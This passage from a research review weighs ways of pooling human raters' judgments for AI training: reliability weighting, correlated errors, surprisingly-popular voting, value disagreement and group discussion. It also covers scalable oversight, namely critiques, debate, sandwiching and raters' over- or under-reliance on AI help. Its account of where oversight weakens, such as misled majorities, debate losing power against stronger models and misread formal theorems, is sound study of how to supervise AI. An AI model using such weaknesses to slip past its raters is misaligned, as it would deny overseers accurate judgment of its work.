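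|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Cao and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |

The gains of up to 7 points that Cao and colleagues advertise come from data that didn't record who made each judgment. They treated all the judgments as one rater's, so that experiment can't show whether weighting raters helps. Huang and colleagues' second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify raters either, so they grouped the judgments by their position in the list.

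Part of Huang and colleagues' gain on MultiPref may come from discarding difficult comparisons. Their method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, while equal weighting classed 12% as ties, and they removed ties before training in both cases. In a further experiment without the reliability estimates, the Llama model's win rate was 35.8%, hardly better than with equal weights. The estimates therefore mattered, but estimating reliability also produced the extra ties. Training an equally weighted model on the same reduced set of comparisons would show how much of the gain came from discarding them.

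These win rates also depend on an AI rater's preferences. Jha found that AI raters agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers more often than with its experts, so a higher win rate doesn't show that the new model makes fewer mistakes. The results are encouraging for developers who already have several judgments per answer and know who gave them, but the effect on factual accuracy is still unknown.

### Shared errors

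The voting formulas assume that raters make mistakes independently. If they share a mistake, adding more raters repeats it. For numerical ratings whose errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging n raters is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of .3, five raters are worth about 2.3 independent raters, and no number of raters is worth more than 3.3.

A vote can also make a common mistake more frequent. The third part of *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Bali, Basu and colleagues, 2024) cites a fingerprint experiment by Tangen and colleagues that compared individual verdicts with the most common verdict among three people.

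| | False matches, alone | False matches, three people | Missed matches, alone | Missed matches, three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.8% | 0% | 15% | 4% |
| Novices | 60% | 71% | 24% | 21% |

Voting removed all the experts' false matches and most of their missed matches. The novices, however, were already wrong about most of the non-matching prints, so their majority vote was wrong more often than a single novice.

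Raters of AI may share errors because they read the same guidelines or because a persuasive answer misleads most of them. Shared working conditions could have the same effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues mathematically that a bias among distressed raters could survive averaging and enter the reward model. Its numbers are illustrative, so the argument shows that the problem is possible but not how large it is.

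### When the best rater looks worst

Estimating weights from agreement can give a misled majority more influence. Suppose five raters judge ten answers, four of which contain a convincing mistake. Four raters approve all ten answers, and the fifth rejects only the four with mistakes. Measured against the majority's verdicts, the first four raters appear to be 100% accurate and the fifth 60%, but the first four are actually 60% accurate and the fifth 100%. The Dawid and Skene method starts from the majority's verdicts here, so it estimates that the fifth rater is unreliable and assigns a higher probability to the flawed answers being correct.

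The method of Cao and colleagues has an additional risk, because it also relies on the predictions of the model it is training. If the model gives answer A a 90% chance of being better, but a rater who is 80% reliable prefers B, the method calculates a 31% chance that the rater is right and trains the model mostly towards A. This is useful if the rater clicked the wrong button, but harmful if they noticed an error that the model failed to detect. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method might fail if training began with a badly misaligned model.

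In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) explain why it isn't always possible to tell from the data alone which raters are right. If every score and every β changes sign, the reward model makes the same predictions, but the best answers become the worst and reliable raters become adversaries. Their method lets β be negative, so it can learn from someone who consistently chooses the wrong option. In synthetic tests, it found the correct direction in about 99% of the runs in which most raters were reliable. When adversaries outnumbered reliable raters, it could settle on the reverse. The raters were simulated and the main tests involved controlling robots, so that rate may not apply to people judging language models.

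Gold items can break this symmetry, because a developer can hold the correct answers to these items fixed in the calculation. The weights then depend partly on accuracy and not only on agreement. In the example with ten answers, though, this would help only if the gold items included convincing mistakes.

### Using confidence and predictions about others

A developer can also weight each judgment by the rater's stated confidence. If stated confidence were perfectly calibrated, the best weight would be log(c/(1 − c)), where c is the stated probability of being right. But a rater who said 100% would get an infinite weight, so a single overconfident rater could decide every vote. The developer would first have to replace each stated confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level.

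Huang and colleagues also tried a simpler way of using confidence on MultiPref, removing the comparisons raters felt least sure about and weighting the rest equally. The Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 36.1%, less than the 38.3% they got by estimating reliability. Using confidence also does little to correct for a misled majority, because people tend to feel surer of the answers that most others give.

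In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method for this situation. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people chose than the group predicted. One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes and expect most others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the method picks it even if it is in the minority.

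The same could happen with a fluent proof that contains a false step. Suppose 70% of raters approve the proof, and on average they predict that 90% will approve. The other 30% spot the false step but realise that it is easy to miss, so they predict that 70% will approve. The average prediction across all raters is 84%. Since only 70% approve, rejection is surprisingly popular and the method correctly rejects the proof.

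This depends on the minority knowing that others will be fooled. If the raters who spotted the false step thought it was obvious and predicted 20% approval, the average prediction would fall to 69%. Approval would then be slightly more popular than expected, and the method would accept the proof. The method also can't help if nobody notices the mistake.

Prelec and colleagues tested this method on subjects such as state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices, and it produced about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. None of the tests involved rating AI answers. The method also needs enough raters per question to measure the gap between votes and predictions, while much AI training data has only a few judgments per answer. A developer could still collect predictions on a small sample to find out which kinds of answer mislead the majority. This partly answers Hertwig's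 question about whether anything can identify such problems in advance.

### Disagreement about values

All of these methods assume that a question has one true answer or one true ordering of the options. Weighting by accuracy therefore suits what Coyne calls the evidence role. Coyne's example is from 2022, when DeepMind researchers asked raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. If raters are instead asked which of two jokes is in better taste, a method meant to find unreliable raters will reduce the influence of people with unusual taste.

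Some of this disagreement follows a pattern. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, predicted individual raters' scores from the text and the rater's identity and demographic group. On a dataset of toxic comments with over 17,000 raters, their model beat every alternative for every demographic group. On a dataset about the safety of AI conversations, where demographics predicted little, a language model did better. A pattern between groups shows that the disagreement isn't random, but it doesn't prove that the groups have different values, since one group might be worse at noticing sarcasm.

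Asking the same question twice can help distinguish careless raters, who will often change their verdict, from raters with unusual but firm opinions, who won't. The Dawid and Skene method would give both a low weight. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding or down-weighting careless responses but preserving the unusual but firm ones with methods designed to represent different views. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, which learns several reward functions from the disagreements instead of a single one that follows the majority.

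Negative weights are particularly risky here. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing the judgments of someone who persistently disagrees could override a legitimate minority view. For example, if a rater from a small religious community objected to certain jokes, a negative weight would make the model more likely to tell those jokes.

### Discussion or separate judgments?

Raters can also settle a disagreement by talking. Bali and colleagues tested this with 23 groups of 5 to 12 Australians. The groups heard 12 pairs of poor-quality recordings from the earlier experiment on individual listeners, and half of the pairs had the same speaker. For each pair, members first gave likelihood ratios without conferring. They then discussed the recordings in a video call until they reached an answer everyone could accept. The researchers told them not to decide by majority vote or averaging.

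The groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the members' separate answers and, to the researchers' surprise, more accurate than the geometric mean of those answers. In an earlier experiment they cite, people who saw others' numerical estimates without discussing them became more confident, but their average estimate got worse. Discussion may help because people can explain what they heard and ask to hear it again.

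However, the comparison may have been unfair to the pooled answers. Suppose eight listeners each say that a recording is twice as likely if the speakers are the same. Their geometric mean is also 2. If they had judged independently, the eight factors would multiply to 256. Listeners to the same recording aren't fully independent, so the right figure lies in between, but the geometric mean doesn't treat their agreement as extra evidence. The scoring system penalises such caution, and the pooled answers were more cautious than the ones the groups agreed on. Bali and colleagues didn't report how often the pooled answers favoured the wrong side, so discussion might have improved how strongly the groups stated their conclusions more than their ability to tell speakers apart.

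Discussion did not remove the shared bias towards "different speakers", which was typically about the same in the separate, pooled and agreed answers. The groups also still varied widely. On the log-likelihood-ratio cost, where lower is better and 1 means no useful information, the best group scored 0.38, the median group 0.68 and the worst 1.18. The automatic system scored 0.60 on the same recordings and beat 18 of the 23 groups, even though the researchers had chosen a set with an unusually large share of its weak cases.

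Discussion also takes a lot of time. The sessions lasted up to an hour and three-quarters, so a group of eight could spend more than an hour of combined time on each pair. A developer could collect separate judgments on every answer and hold discussions only where accurate raters disagree. Recording the separate judgments first, as Bali and colleagues did, would preserve a lone rater's objection even if the group later talked that rater out of it.

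## Raters who work with AI help

Choosing and weighting raters helps only if some of them can judge the answer. If nobody on a panel can follow a long proof, weighting their guesses won't show whether the proof is correct. Scalable oversight methods are meant to supply the missing knowledge by giving raters help from AI systems. But this help may be wrong, and a rater who needs it can't easily tell.

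### Three approaches

The simplest kind of help is a critique. One model answers a question, a second model lists what seems wrong with the answer, and the rater checks the list. A rater who would never have found a false step in a proof may still recognise it after reading the critique.

Critiques have worked well for computer code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues, whose critic models caught more bugs than unaided people. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone. But Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, point out that people working with a critic performed no better than the critic alone. The person may mainly have removed false alarms.

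Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, usually over several rounds, and the rater picks the winner. A rater who knows little about the subject could still choose correctly if a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers often compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. A rater who always believed this adviser would score 50%.

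The third approach, called sandwiching, tests such help. Researchers choose a subject on which a model is more accurate than the rater but less accurate than human experts. The rater works with the model but not the experts, whose answers researchers use only to score the result. If the rater gets close to the experts' accuracy, the same kind of help might work on questions that no expert can answer.

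Bowman and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 and found that people talking to a model answered hard questions better than either did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when the conversation went beyond one exchange. They suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Doing this raises accuracy even if nobody detects a mistake, and the benefit shrinks as models learn the facts that people used to supply.

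### Debate and the rater's beliefs

The first debate experiments had mixed results. In 2022, short debates failed to help people with reading comprehension, as Carro, Mester and colleagues recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the rater couldn't see. Khan and colleagues tested AI debaters with the same advantage in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and non-expert raters reached up to 88% accuracy. As described earlier, those raters had trained for the task and passed a screening, so debate may not fully explain their accuracy. Hiding the text also guaranteed that the debaters had useful information the raters lacked.

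Newer experiments have tested whether debate works for people who already hold a belief about the question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims before and after three rounds of questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser.

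| Raters' beliefs | Correct before single adviser | Correct after | Correct before debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |

The method mattered more than the raters' beliefs. Overall, raters were 10 points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. The two groups' accuracy differed by 2 points after a debate. After hearing a single adviser, sceptics were 8 points more accurate, but this gap wasn't statistically significant.

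Debate also made raters' confidence more informative. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a rater's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% gives a score of 0.25. Raters scored 0.231 after a debate but 0.335 after a single adviser, so a developer would have done better to ignore the confidence of raters who had a single adviser.

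Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person judged one pair, and about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

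The debate group's rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages imply that 92 people read a debate and 80 consulted the adviser, so the 9-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started with unusually low accuracy. If many of its members were guessing at first, guessing again would have raised their accuracy somewhat even without the debate. The result is encouraging mainly because it agrees with the earlier experiments.

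People who were less confident before the debate gained about 4 points more than the others, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either. Confidence after the debate was a more useful predictor. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61% of all judgments after the debate were right, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence. Voting also helped, with groups right 62.5% of the time by majority vote and 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence, a difference of about two groups out of 72. Discussing the debate with other people didn't improve accuracy.

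The same kind of debate had mixed results with AI raters, perhaps because they already knew most of the answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the rater lacks. Supplying that information may not be enough as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate had the highest success rate of four oversight games, but success in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

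### Help can hide differences between raters

A rater who doesn't know the subject may do best by accepting all of a good model's answers. In the first of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a GPT-3.5 model, whose initial answers were right on three of the four. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting every initial answer would have scored 75%. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They weren't significantly more accurate overall, but they did better than the others when the model was wrong.

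The second experiment gave raters more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. Those with the list averaged 73% accuracy, compared with 74% for those without it. A separate group of ten people who did the research without any AI help also averaged 73%.

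Scores varied much more in the unaided group than in the aided groups. The unaided group's scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, and its two best members, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who saw the AI's answers. In the aided groups, the standard deviation was only 4 to 6 points. Luck alone would produce about 6 points on 48 questions, so the unaided group had a true spread of roughly 10 points and the aided groups had little or none, as expected if people mostly followed the AI. Anyone who always followed it would score exactly 75%. The AI's answers may have lowered the best raters' scores as well as raising the worst raters' scores, but the unaided group had only ten people, too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers didn't assign them at random.

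Raters differed so little in accuracy that personal traits had little to predict. Neither native-level English nor experience in medicine, law or invented languages had a significant effect in the main analysis. In the first experiment, people with better numeracy were somewhat more accurate (r = .25), but numeracy wasn't a significant predictor in the fuller analyses. Four questions per person are also far too few to measure anyone's accuracy well.

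Online research made the freelancers more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A rater who confirms one true detail in a wrong answer may take that detail as support for the conclusion. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't remove the problem.

### Evidence or a verdict

The information shown to raters can matter as much as how good the AI is. Jain and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, had people check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Judged against labels from high-quality human raters, an AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual people on 75.1%. But on 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was low, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of people was right on 71.3%.

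The researchers then tested nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences, with about 72 people in each group. Overall accuracy improved significantly only when people saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict.

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
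| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence were right 84% of the time when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help, which cancelled out the benefit. A one-round debate made no significant difference whether the AI was right or wrong. Unlike the raters in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, these raters couldn't question the debaters, and they could search the web themselves.

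When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who had gained practice, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, search results and quotations no longer helped, and the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence now reduced accuracy. A tool that helps new raters may therefore hinder experienced ones. Practice seems to have raised accuracy more than help did, since help had added about 4 points, but the two gains were measured on different sets of sentences. Some of the improvement could also be due to weaker raters dropping out.

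### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a tool too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (December 2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues had 373 people judge ten written statements about events such as car accidents. Each statement appeared with a verdict from an imaginary lie detector, on a scale from "certainly a lie" to "certainly true". The researchers produced the verdicts from the known answers and told participants that the detector was either 54% or 89% accurate.

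The better detector's ratings ranked a random truth above a random lie 90% of the time. After people adjusted those ratings, the figure fell to 76%. That is far above the 56% typical of unaided raters, but people would have done better by leaving the ratings unchanged. The weaker detector's figure was 54%, and it was 57% after people adjusted its ratings, which wasn't a significant difference.

People's ratings were furthest from the detector's when it gave a confident "lie" rating, but this could happen even if the confidence didn't make them less willing to follow it. Suppose the scale runs from 0 (lie) to 100 (true), and a rater always answers halfway between the detector's rating and 50. If the detector's rating is 45, the rater answers 47.5, which is 2.5 points away. If it is 5, the rater answers 27.5, which is 22.5 points away. The second answer is closer to "lie" but further from the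 detector's rating. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that people rejected good advice.

Truth bias probably contributed, since people on average moved "lie" verdicts 19 points towards the truth but "true" verdicts only 5 points towards a lie. Loconte and colleagues add that accusing someone has negative social consequences, which may apply less to an AI system. Participants who thought they were better than the detector also moved further from its verdicts (r = .34), while familiarity with machine learning made no significant difference. Some distrust would be reasonable outside the experiment, because real lie-detection software often works poorly on new kinds of statement.

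Comparing voices raises the same problem. Basu and colleagues designed a version of their experiment in which new North American listeners also saw the automatic system's likelihood ratio for each pair of recordings. The instructions explained the system and showed how it had performed on more than 88,000 other pairs. Anyone who copied its answers would have beaten every unaided listener. Listeners could do better than the system only if they knew when to overrule it. In an earlier experiment that Basu and colleagues describe, ten listeners saw the scores of a system they already knew, and only one made fewer errors than the system alone.

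### Traits that should matter

A good aided rater has to accept right advice and reject wrong advice. A test therefore needs two figures, an approach that Jain and colleagues credit to Schemmer and colleagues. One is the share of initially wrong answers that a rater corrects after right advice. The other is the share of initially right answers that the rater keeps after wrong advice. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% and 0%, and someone who never did would score 0% and 100%. The single-adviser sessions run by Rahman and colleagues provide both figures:

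| Raters' beliefs | Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | Kept a right answer after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 77.5% | 39.5% |
| Sceptical | 72.1% | 60.9% |

Willingness to revise therefore helps only if it is selective. The sceptics accepted right advice almost as often as the others but resisted wrong advice much more often. The comparison covers two groups and one subject, and each person completed only six or seven of these sessions on average, so it doesn't show that selective revision is a lasting trait. Low initial confidence isn't a reliable sign of selective revision. After a debate, people who started with low confidence were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for moderate confidence and 70.7% for high confidence.

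Knowing when to rely on a tool is an equally plausible trait. The experiments show that many people lack this skill, but not whether someone who has it with one tool will have it with another. A developer could find out by giving raters gold items on which the AI help is sometimes wrong, then repeating the test with a different model.

Skill at checking sources may also help raters, but this is more of a conjecture. Quotations helped raters in the fact-checking experiment, but nobody measured whether they helped more when raters were better at reading sources. A direct test could include references that don't exist and real ones that don't support the claim. Raters might also need to judge which leads are worth following. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, experts thought that only about 40% of the AI-written research questions were likely to help a non-expert.

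Subject expertise may still matter a great deal. Most of these experiments deliberately used non-experts, so they provide little evidence of how much a specialist would gain from the same help.

### When a computer checks the proof

A computer can check some mathematical answers in place of a rater. A person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from fixed logical rules. Nobody has to understand the proof to know that it is valid, so a rater's traits don't affect that verdict.

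People must still confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when both are natural numbers, so a formula can look familiar but mean something different. A faulty definition might also describe objects that can't exist, and then any claim about all of them is trivially true. To find such mistakes, a rater must know both the subject and the formal language, but has to read only the theorem and its definitions.

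Asking several AI systems whether the statement is right may not be enough. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a 2026 study of programming tasks with incomplete instructions, in which models chose the same wrong interpretation. If the systems misread a theorem in the same way, a valid proof of the wrong statement could pass every check.
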